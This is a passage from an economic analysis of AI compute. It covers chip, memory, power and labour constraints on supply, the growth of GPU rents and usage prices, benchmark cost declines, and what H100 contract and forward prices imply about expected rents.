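Some capacity will arrive sooner because TSMC had already started constructing the buildings or could convert older production lines. In April, on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that new N3 factories would start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. This was a change of policy, because TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size. In October, 张 reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC had brought the Arizona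 factory forward to the third quarter of 2027 and added another factory in Taiwan for early 2028.

TSMC's capital spending rose from about $41 billion in 2025 to a planned $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 was $75 billion. But this spending is slow to increase wafer output. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that TSMC's total capacity had historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, and that the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

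### Memory, packaging and servers

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the newest version nearly four times as much, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Each new GPU generation also carries more HBM. Nvidia put 50% more on Blackwell Ultra and Rubin than on Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra is due to have about four times as much as Rubin.

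Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for three or four years. They started building again only after prices had jumped, so Dylan Patel expects little extra output before late 2027 or 2028.

Until then, most additional memory for AI has to come from phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, this would free about 7% of all DRAM. That is nearly 80% as many bits as the HBM that AI chips needed in 2026. But HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would yield only about 27% of the HBM needed, even if factories could switch at once. A 10% fall in shipments, closer to what Chiam and colleagues expected, would free much less.

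Advanced packaging, which joins processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base, limited the production of AI chips in earlier years. This constraint has eased because TSMC can outsource some of the work to specialist companies, and Intel offers an alternative method. TSMC also has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can use.

Servers are quick to assemble but have become much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. By spring, customers were waiting until June or July for new Blackwell systems. Installing them also takes time. According to Dylan Patel, about 15% of new Blackwell GPUs need to be reseated or sent back, and some cloud companies take six months to get a cluster working.

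### Buildings and power

A data centre is much easier to build than a chip factory. Amazon has finished one in eight months. Power can take longer, and Elon Musk has said that parts for the turbines he wanted were sold out beyond 2030. But Dylan Patel thinks power won't limit AI for long because there are many ways to produce it. Three companies make about 60 gigawatts of the most efficient gas turbines a year, and data centres also run on modified aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries.

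These alternatives can cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. The difference hardly matters to an AI company. Dylan Patel calculates that doubling the price of power would raise the full cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

Workers could be harder to find. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel expects builders to cope by ordering large finished sections from factories in Asia, which leaves less wiring and plumbing to do on site.

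Local rules can stop or delay a particular data centre. Operators need air pollution permits, and those who want grid power often wait years for a connection. Many avoid the wait by generating power on site, and Dylan Patel expects about half of new capacity to do so by the end of the decade. Others move to places with fewer restrictions, such as rural Texas. Local limits are therefore more likely to change where companies build than how much they build, although similar restrictions across many states would be harder to avoid.

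People in the industry disagree about whether chips or power is the tighter limit. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei said cloud companies had told him that silicon was the bottleneck, because they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. Those companies want more chips from TSMC, so they have a reason to play down other problems. In November, Nvidia's Colette Kress talked about land, power and buildings. She has her own interest in customers being ready when Nvidia's chips arrive. Both can be right, since the hyperscalers secured power early and many newer companies didn't. 박 reports that TSMC sent its own team to inspect American data centres and power supplies, and concluded that demand for chips still exceeded what it could make.

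### Where threefold growth comes from

Dwarkesh Patel splits the yearly growth of AI compute into three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

The first factor is the yearly gain from Moore's law. The second is low because chipmakers can't get EUV machines any faster. It is fairly consistent with ASML's plans, which imply that the number of machines in use will grow about 25% a year.

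The third factor contributed the most, but its contribution can't last. TSMC used to make most of its N3 wafers into chips for phones and PCs. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their AI chips to N3, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI took just under 60% of the wafers. They expect 86% in 2027. That increase would multiply the number of AI wafers by 1.43, but going from 86% to 100% would multiply it by only 1.16. After that, compute could grow only through better chips (1.4 times a year) and factory expansion (1.2 times a year), which together give about 1.7 times a year.

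Forecasts of electrical capacity point to a similar slowdown. Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects companies to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. He called 80 in 2028 the upper bound. If each new gigawatt also does 1.4 times as much work as one added the year before, the two forecasts compare as follows:

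| Year | Growth in new compute, from wafers | Growth in new compute, from gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.43 = 2.4 | 1.4 × 50 ÷ 30 = 2.3 |
| 2028 | 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.16 = 2.0 | 1.4 × 70 ÷ 50 = 2.0 |
| Later | 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.7 | – |

Both forecasts rely on SemiAnalysis' data, so their close match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The factor of 1.4 may also be too low for 2027. Vera Rubin doubles performance per watt, and if the average new gigawatt improved by as much, new compute would grow 3.3-fold that year.

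Phone makers are moving from N3 to N2, TSMC's next process, and AI chips will follow them. AI could then displace phones a second time, though the extra processors would also need memory. Taking the phones' remaining N3 wafers would have added little AI compute in 2026. If phone makers had given up a quarter of those wafers, TSMC could have made about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, according to Chiam and colleagues. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is about two gigawatts, compared with the 30 added that year.

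Rents depend on the total compute in use, whose growth slows more gradually than that of production. Suppose production has tripled every year for a long time and then grows only 1.7-fold a year. If owners don't scrap anything, total compute grows 2.1-fold in the first year of the slowdown, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third.

Whether rents rise depends on demand. With an elasticity of 1, if supply grows 1.8-fold in a year and the amount customers want at a given price grows 2.4-fold, the unit price of compute rises by a third. If the amount they want grows only 1.5-fold, the price falls by 17%. The wafer limit could therefore cause a long shortage, but not if demand growth also slows.

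OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid other customers and so keep tripling their own compute after the world's total stops growing that fast. Everyone else would then get a shrinking share of a supply that is growing more slowly, and smaller customers would probably notice the shortage first.

### Why chipmakers don't build faster

A chip factory looks like an extraordinarily good investment. In the August 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that $6 billion of factory investment is enough to produce a gigawatt of chips every year. He assumed that each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips earn revenue for five years, the second year's for four, and so on:

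(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

Even if other companies in the chain take half of that, the rest is more than 100 times the factory investment. He wondered why investors weren't paying for many more factories.

The ratio exaggerates the return, because the factory is only a small part of what customers have to pay for. Five gigawatts of working data centres cost about $250 billion. The ratio also assumes $100 billion per gigawatt, twice the most that Anthropic had earned. At the usual rent of about $13 billion, the 15 gigawatt-years in the example bring in $195 billion, which doesn't cover the data centres. At Anthropic's $50 billion, they bring in $750 billion, or three times the cost. AI companies therefore have good reason to want more chips, but their return would be far below a hundredfold.

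Extra factories would still be profitable if demand held up. Dylan Patel attributes the lag to suppliers planning for less demand the further they are down the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and some companies further down the chain plan for half. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, probably has fewer than 1,000 people working on those mirrors. In early 2026 it didn't think it would need to make enough for 100 machines a year. By August it did, though Patel thought it should plan for more.

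A shortage also gives suppliers less reason to expand if they don't raise prices to match it, because their customers then keep most of the extra profit. According to Dylan Patel, ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. He thinks anyone who could buy one for $400 million and wait would be able to resell it for over $1 billion, but he doubts ASML would allow this. TSMC has also held back on price. Its factories ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, yet its average wafer price was lower than analysts had expected, S&P Global (2026) reported.

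AI companies could in principle pay suppliers to expand. Dylan Patel says giving Carl Zeiss $10 billion would make a difference, though every other company in the supply chain would need similar help. He doesn't expect AI companies to do this soon because they don't have enough cash. He puts their combined 2027 revenue at hundreds of billions of dollars, while the industry as a whole will invest about $2 trillion, including $200 billion in chipmaking equipment.

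Suppliers also have good reasons to be cautious. A new factory takes three to five years to reach full output and many more to pay for itself, and the customers who ask for it can change their minds before then. Firm orders reduce that risk. Nvidia got a larger share of N3 than Google or Amazon partly because it committed earlier, placed orders it couldn't cancel, and in some cases may have paid deposits. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way by October 2026, 张 reported, so it had become at least somewhat less cautious.

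### Higher costs or scarcity?

GPU rental prices can rise because compute has become more expensive to produce, or because customers are competing for too little of it. The difference matters for forecasts because only the increase caused by scarcity disappears once supply catches up.

Higher costs can't directly explain why owners charged more to rent out H100s they already had, because they had bought the memory in those machines before its price went up. Higher costs affect the rental price of old chips only indirectly, by making new chips more expensive or delaying them.

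By a rough calculation, this indirect effect was fairly small. Dylan Patel says that memory made up about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026, after its price had roughly tripled. On the newest chips, the hardware for an H100's worth of performance costs about $1.00 an hour, by the estimate used earlier for scarcity rent. If memory accounts for $0.30 of that and used to cost a third as much, its price rise added $0.20 an hour. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by $0.65 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. Server makers also raised their margins, so the total effect of hardware prices was probably somewhat larger than $0.20.

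Most of the increase in memory prices was scarcity profit for memory makers. They charged more because phone, PC and server makers were bidding for the same supply, not because a chip took four times as much labour and equipment to make. Cloud companies see that profit as a higher cost, but it should shrink when new memory factories open.

The HBM shortage may get worse before it improves. Chiam and colleagues point out that ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers no longer had a financial reason to favor HBM. To get more of it, Nvidia and others will probably have to offer higher prices in their contracts for 2027. Nvidia would then have to accept lower margins or charge more for its GPUs. It had barely raised GPU prices by mid-2026.

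Some production costs have gone up. TSMC said on its April earnings call that it expects its factories outside Taiwan to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. At a 66% margin, TSMC spends $34 to make chips it sells for $100, so losing three to four points means its costs rise by about 10%. On-site power also costs more than grid power. But each of these adds only cents to the hourly cost of a GPU, and better chips can offset that within a year.

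### Earlier shortages and gluts

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. The loser would pay the change in value of $1,000 worth of the metals. Prices fell by more than half, and Ehrlich paid $576.

As Dwarkesh Patel notes, Ehrlich would have won the bet in some other decades. He would have won if it had been made in 2000, because China's building boom raised demand for metals faster than mining companies could open new mines. Whether prices fall within ten years therefore depends on whether the decade begins before or after a burst of investment.

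Dwarkesh Patel thinks metals are a poor comparison for compute, because chipmakers have a harder time expanding than miners do and their customers have fewer substitutes. The first point is doubtful over a decade, since a new mine can take longer to open than a chip factory. The second applies more to hardware than to compute as a whole. A company can't easily replace a GPU, but it can get by with less compute by using a smaller model or writing better software, much as manufacturers learned to use less copper.

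Memory chips have gone through shortages and gluts for decades. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds, and the new factories all open at about the same time. DRAM prices climbed steeply in 2017, then more than halved between late 2018 and late 2019. They fell again before 2023, and manufacturers' losses that year left them with too few factories in 2026. Factories for AI processors also take a long time to build and compete for the same equipment. But TSMC has no equal competitor in making the most advanced processors, so it can expand more cautiously than the few large memory makers, which sell nearly identical products and can't control what their rivals build. A glut therefore seems more likely to begin in memory, which would make AI servers cheaper without immediately adding many more GPUs.

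GPUs have had gluts too. Cryptocurrency miners bought huge numbers of graphics cards in 2017 and again in 2021. When coin prices crashed in 2018, shops were left with unsold cards and Nvidia's sales fell sharply. In September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need GPUs, and miners sold their cards second-hand. Both times, the demand came from one activity and vanished within months, long before chipmakers could cut production.

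AI has far more uses than cryptocurrency mining, and customers for AI compute have signed contracts for years ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent so much of the new compute that a setback at either could still cause a sudden glut of sublet servers, like the earlier glut of second-hand mining cards.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s was closer to the AI boom in size and in its use of debt. Telecom companies laid cables across continents and oceans, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through one fibre, so each cable could carry far more than planned. Prices for capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

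Traffic kept growing quickly throughout the crash, but prices fell because capacity had grown even faster. The same could happen to AI if software keeps multiplying what each GPU can do. In 2026, however, customers were using nearly every GPU they could get, whereas much of the fibre had never carried any traffic. But unused fibre lasts for decades, so cable owners who could survive the crash could wait for prices to recover, while GPU owners can't wait that long for rents to do so.

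## AI usage prices: what a given result costs

Few customers of AI companies ever see the rent of a GPU. They pay for summaries, repaired programs and answered questions, and the compute cost of each is

cost per result = rental price × GPU-hours needed

A result can get cheaper while GPU rents rise, as with the law firm's contract summaries. If the rent rises 40% but a better model and better software cut the GPU hours to a third, the compute costs 53% less. A 29% cut in hours would be enough to offset the higher rent.

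Part of the saving comes from software that keeps the chip busier, and part comes from more efficient models. Dylan Patel says GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run than GPT-4 partly because it uses fewer of its parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) for each token.

### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a test from Epoch AI's records and multiplied it by the lowest token price on offer at the time. The prices, from archived pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each test, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation

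ln(price of running the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × year

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in the natural log of price among models with equal scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, *c* was about −1.67, so the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year.

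The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive to run than an earlier one. The table gives the yearly factor by which prices fell.

| Test | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 1.6 | – |

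The software result is based on only 13 data points, so it is compatible with no fall in prices. Prices clearly fell on the other two tests, but it is unclear by how much.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in the price of a given result. Many companies can sell the same open-weight model, which keeps margins thin, so Gundlach and colleagues used those models to isolate technical progress. They took the yearly factors by which open-weight prices fell, divided them by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, and attributed the rest, a bit over threefold a year, to better algorithms. The 1.43 is slightly too high because it comes from reading Rahman's 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. The correct factor is 1.3. Sellers' costs also depend on GPU rents rather than chip prices. One-year H100 contracts got about 20% cheaper a year between spring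 2024 and October 2025, a factor of 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 3.7 a year for everything else. If rents had instead risen by 40% a year, those other gains would still have made a given result about 62% cheaper each year.

The data end just as rents began to rise, so they can't show whether sellers passed the increase on. The method might have missed it anyway, because Gundlach and colleagues left out cases where an old model's price went up. They believe these increases mostly happened when cheap providers stopped offering the model. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring technical progress, but it would also remove increases caused by expensive GPUs.

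### Newer estimates

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found an even faster fall. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

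The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a reduction in the compute needed.

Token prices adjusted for model quality have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices to a capability score based on 64 benchmarks and ran a hedonic regression, the method Byrne and colleagues used for Intel's processors. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price fell only 7% a year. AI companies, like Intel, rarely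 reprice old products, so most of the fall in quality-adjusted prices comes when a better model is released at a similar price.

Half of the fall that Zhu found happened in two months, February and September 2025. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026, when GPU rents rose sharply. That is weak evidence of a link, because an index that moves in a few large steps can easily go seven months without a drop. The 40% figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks Zhu used to link older and newer models may have leaked into training data, and without them the fall is about 29% to 32% a year.

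Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily. This decline also came from new models rather than price cuts.

| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a test score | From 2023 | 92% |
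| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score | April 2024–November 2025 | 79–91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | 2024–2026 | About 70% |
| Zhu | List prices of tokens, adjusted for quality | January 2025–July 2026 | 40% |
| Zhu | List prices of the same models | January 2025–July 2026 | 7% |

The estimates at the top and bottom of the table differ mainly because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the cheapest option and includes settings that let a strong model answer with few tokens. Zhu averages across all models on sale, including poor-value ones, and uses the price per token rather than per answer. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but could not tell whether the price had fallen or risen because Artificial Analysis had measured token use only once, in the summer of 2026.

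A business's savings are probably closer to the middle of the table than to the top. Benchmark prices leave out the retries, automatic checks and human approval that real work involves, as one reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out. The software company Notion cut its AI costs per unit by about two-thirds in two years, or 42% a year, by sending easy requests to cheaper models, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an analysis by a venture capital firm.

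### What users of the best models pay

Customers who always want the best model have saved less. Wing lists OpenAI's flagship launch prices per million input tokens as $30 for GPT-4, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo, $5 for GPT-4o and $1.25 for GPT-5. The price rose again to about $5 with GPT-5.5 in 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median token price across the market fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 by early 2026. The most expensive model, o1-pro, cost $150, or 15,000 times as much as the cheapest.

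Customers also use more tokens than they used to. Wing cites an OpenRouter study in which the median prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in late 2023 to more than 6,000 two years later. Sending 1,500 tokens to GPT-4 cost 4.5 cents, and sending 6,000 to GPT-5.5 cost 3 cents. The price per token fell by 83%, but the cost of a typical prompt fell by only a third. Stanford researchers found that a coding task done by an agent takes roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a question to a coding chatbot. If the question costs two cents, the agent's task costs $20 at the same token price.

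The customer gets more for the $20. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years. Over the same period, the software tasks they could handle grew from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If that means three seconds to three hours, tasks became 3,600 times as long, and models used about 28 times as many tokens for each minute of human work. The largest models also had about 4,000 times as many parameters, so each token took more computation.

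Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a test rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Only five to seven models set records on each test, so the range is rough. But higher spending did account for some of the progress. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement in the logit score among best-value models falls from 1.30 to 0.68 when the regression controls for price.

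In reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given capability drops rapidly after a model first achieves it. Customers' bills keep rising only if they keep moving to newer and harder uses, as many do.

### When efficiency raises demand for compute

In January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day as investors feared that efficient AI would need fewer GPUs. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Epoch AI responded that better algorithms would probably increase spending on compute. Such algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model, and they make AI cheap enough to replace other things businesses pay for, especially human work.

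Others made the same prediction by citing the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. In its essay, Epoch AI is cautious about the comparison. Most studies of modern energy markets find that better efficiency leads people to use somewhat more energy, but not enough to cancel the saving. More efficient cars mostly save fuel, while more efficient use of water has often raised total consumption.

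Whether AI's share of all spending grows as AI gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods, which measures how strongly buyers shift towards AI when its relative price falls. The share grows if the elasticity is above one. Because AI is still a small part of the economy, an elasticity above one roughly means that a 1% fall in the price of AI results makes customers buy over 1% more of them.

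A short derivation shows what this means for GPUs. Let *P* be the rent, *h* the GPU-hours per result, *e* the elasticity of demand for results, and *B* the number of results that customers would buy at one dollar each. If compute is the only cost, customers buy *B* × (*P* × *h*)^(−*e*) results. Multiplying by *h* gives

GPU-hours wanted = *B* × *P*^(−*e*) × *h*^(1−*e*)

When *h* falls, this total rises only if *e* is above one. Suppose better software cuts the hours per result to a third:

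| Elasticity (*e*) | GPU-hours wanted at the old rent | Rent if the number of GPUs is fixed | Cost per result at the new rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −42% | −67% | −89% |
| 1 | No change | No change | −67% |
| 1.5 | +73% | +44% | −52% |
| 2 | +200% | +73% | −42% |

The cost of a result falls in every row, whether rents fall, stay the same or rise.

Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were rapidly improving. Spending has kept growing since. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. But this doesn't prove that the elasticity is above one, because AI also became able to do new kinds of work, which raises *B*. The token estimates of Demirer and colleagues are consistent with an elasticity below one for the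 market as a whole. In that case, efficiency alone would lower rents, and new abilities would have to account for the rise.

Demand can also stop responding to lower prices. Spending on computers reached about 1% of GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI thinks AI could escape this pattern if it learns to do most human jobs. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and all computing hardware about 0.6%, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase in spending on hardware. Epoch AI acknowledges that if progress stalled at the level of chatbots, more efficient algorithms would eventually reduce spending on compute.

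### Does expensive compute favour the best models?

Dwarkesh Patel predicts that high GPU rents will push customers towards the best models and let the developers of those models charge much higher margins. He bases this on the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same amount to the prices of two products makes the better one relatively cheaper. If good apples cost $2 and poor ones $1, a $1 tax on each means the good apples cost 1.5 times as much as the poor ones instead of twice as much, so some buyers switch to them.

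The effect applies to AI if the better model uses the same amount of compute as the weaker one and costs more only because its margin is higher. If the compute costs $2 and the margins are $4 and $1, the prices are $6 and $3, so the better model costs twice as much. If the cost of the compute rises to $10, the prices become $14 and $11, and the better model costs only 27% more.

In Dylan Patel's example, an H100 can produce either one million tokens of Anthropic's Opus or two million of its smaller model, Sonnet, in an hour, and its rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour. The compute for a million tokens then goes from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much, and the gap widens from $1 to $1.50, contrary to Patel's conclusion that the price difference shrinks. Adding the same fixed charge to each model's price per million tokens would make Opus cheaper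 relative to Sonnet, but a higher rent adds twice as much to the cost of Opus because Opus uses twice as much GPU time per token.

In general, higher rents make the better model relatively cheaper only if the ratio of its margin to the other model's is greater than the ratio of their compute use. In the first example, the better model's margin is four times as large and both models use the same amount of compute, so the effect is strong. The effect also requires margins to stay fixed in dollars. If both companies charge the same percentage on top of their compute costs, higher rents don't change the price ratio.

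Dwarkesh Patel has another argument that doesn't depend on the Alchian–Allen effect. He expects a weaker model to use more tokens to get the same result. If the better model finishes a job in one GPU-hour and the weaker one takes two, with the same margins of $4 and $1, then at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour the job costs $6 with the better model and $5 with the weaker one. At a rent of $10, the better model is cheaper, at $14 compared with $21, because it uses fewer GPU-hours.

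Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on the job. GPT-5.6 Luna can answer many science questions for a tiny fraction of what older models cost, so paying for more compute on those questions is a waste. On difficult programming tasks, a weak model may retry many times and still fail. Customers also seem to choose models differently depending on the job. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter's programming tokens halves in about nine weeks as users move to newer models, while its share of translation tokens doesn't decline.

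Wing reports that Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2025 that the open-weight share of business use had dropped from 19% to 13%, although open-weight models were far cheaper. GPU rents were falling at the time, so a preference for the best models isn't in itself evidence that high rents favour them.

### From usage prices back to rents

To work out a rent from a usage price, one also needs the seller's margin and the GPU-hours behind each result:

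rental price = price per result × (1 − margin) ÷ GPU-hours needed

Nvidia's Kress said that token prices fell by nearly 60% between May and November 2026. Suppose GPU rents rose by 20% in that time and compute is again the only cost. If margins stayed the same, the GPU-hours per token must have fallen by about two-thirds. If sellers cut their margins from 80% to 60% of the price, a fall of only about a third would produce the same drop in token prices.

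Prices for finished work are even less informative about the cost of compute. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each customer query that its AI agent resolves. When the cost of compute changes, Intercom's profit on each query changes, but the price stays the same until competition or losses force the company to change it.

The most useful usage price for tracking compute is the price of a single open-weight model that many companies sell. Sellers' margins on it are thin, and the work per token changes only when the software or the chips improve. If most sellers raised their prices for such a model, GPU rents would probably be rising faster than efficiency.

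Usage prices also limit the rent that a company reselling tokens can afford. If a GPU produces two million tokens an hour and the tokens sell for $2 per million, the company can pay at most $4 an hour in rent. If the token price halves while output triples, it can pay up to $6 an hour.

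## Forward prices and forecasts

A forward price is a price two parties agree on now for something one of them will deliver later. For example, an AI company and a neocloud might agree today on $2.00 an hour for GPUs in 2028. People who trade at forward prices lose money when they are wrong, so these prices can be better evidence than predictions in interviews. But few forward prices are public, and they reflect risk and financing as well as expected rents.

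### Why compute differs from oil

Storage ties the forward price of oil to today's price. If a barrel costs $80, and storing and financing it for a month costs $1.50, the price for delivery in a month can't go much above $81.50. Otherwise traders would buy oil now, store it and deliver it for a safe profit. Nobody can do this with compute, because an unused GPU-hour is lost, so the forward price of renting an H100 could be half or twice today's rent.

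Electricity is also hard to store. Economists therefore mostly explain its forward prices by asking whether buyers or sellers are more eager to avoid risk, according to *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026). The same approach works for compute:

forward price = expected future rent + premium for risk

The premium can be negative. An AI company and a neocloud might both expect an H100 to rent for $2.00 an hour next year. If the neocloud has loans to repay, it may accept a forward price of $1.85 to be sure of its income. If the AI company is more worried about running out of compute, it may pay $2.15.

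The purchase price of a GPU loosely links present and future rents. The buyer gets all the hours the chip will ever run, so investors must expect its lifetime rent to cover the price. But rents can follow very different paths and still add up to the same total.

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) proposes a formula for contracts on future GPU-hours. Leaving aside the risk that the provider fails, it is

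forward price = rent today × exp[(*r* + *u* − *q* − *η*) × years]

Here *r* is the interest rate, *u* the yearly cost of reselling the contract, *q* the value of having compute reserved, and *η* the rate at which newer chips reduce the old chip's value. The paper sets *u* near zero and assumes that *r* and *q* roughly cancel, so the result depends almost entirely on *η*. For the first two and a half years after a successor's launch, *η* is 0.25, which lowers the forward price by 22% for each year of waiting. For the next two years, *η* is 0.20, which lowers it by 18% a year.

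These rates reflect Nvidia's release schedule but not changes in demand. The one-year H100 price was $2.00 in late 2024, when Blackwell launched. A 22% yearly fall would have brought it to about $1.40 by April 2026, but the actual midpoint was $2.40. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of ageing than for predicting rents.

### What a three-year contract implies

Contracts of different lengths contain forward prices too. Suppose a customer can rent an H100 for one year at $2.40 an hour or for three years at $2.00. Ignoring interest, the longer contract costs the same as one year at $2.40 followed by two years at

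(3 × $2.00 − $2.40) ÷ 2 = $1.80

If only expected rents separated the two offers, the market would be expecting a fall of about a quarter.

Prepayment weakens that inference. A customer who pays in advance is lending money to the provider, so part of the discount is interest. The next table shows the rent for years two and three that the same two prices imply if the one-year customer prepays a quarter and the rest of each year's rent is due in the middle of the year.

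| Share of the three-year contract prepaid | Implied later rent at 10% interest | Implied later rent at 20% interest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.75 | $1.70 |
| A quarter | $1.87 | $1.95 |
| All | $2.23 | $2.69 |

If the customer prepays in full and the interest rate is 20%, a three-year contract can look cheap even if rents are rising. Large prepayments do happen. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) reports that demand was so strong that neoclouds could ask for enough up front to pay for an entire cluster.

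The customer also risks losing the prepayment if the provider fails. With a 10% chance that the provider closes after the first year and refunds nothing, the customer can expect only 2.8 years of compute. Ignoring interest, this raises the implied later rent from $1.80 to $2.00. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework* treats this risk as larger for old chips, because their falling value weakens the provider's finances. It notes that specialised neoclouds kept operating through the swings in H100 rents from 2022 to 2025, while some companies that had moved from cryptocurrency mining into AI failed.

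The risk that the customer stops paying has the opposite effect. Customers have the most reason to abandon a contract when market rents have dropped below its price, so a careful provider charges more for a long commitment. This higher price can hide an expected fall in rents. SemiAnalysis describes how Nvidia takes on some of this risk by guaranteeing certain neoclouds a minimum revenue.

### What contract prices show

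The available H100 prices don't suggest that the market expected a steep fall. In March 2026, the midpoint for one-year contracts was $2.35, and some AI companies had agreed to pay up to $2.40 for two or three years. If both sides had expected rents to fall 33% a year along with hardware costs, a fair price for three years would have been about $1.66. The comparison is rough because $2.40 was the highest price Dylan Patel mentioned, not an average. But some customers also renewed H100 contracts for four years at the original rates, according to 2ooks (2026), which summarises SemiAnalysis' work.

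Discounts for commitment are larger on the newest chips, such as the 46% gap between Sarı's on-demand and reserved prices for a B300. That gap probably exists partly because rents are expected to fall and partly because cloud companies need signed contracts to borrow against.

Prices for reserved capacity rose during 2026. Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain* reports that Amazon raised its reserved rates by 20% on 1 July, taking the H100 from $4.33 to $5.19 an hour and the B300 from $11.70 to $14.04. It stresses that on-demand prices were softening at the time. Customers were apparently willing to pay more for guaranteed capacity even though compute for immediate use was getting easier to find.

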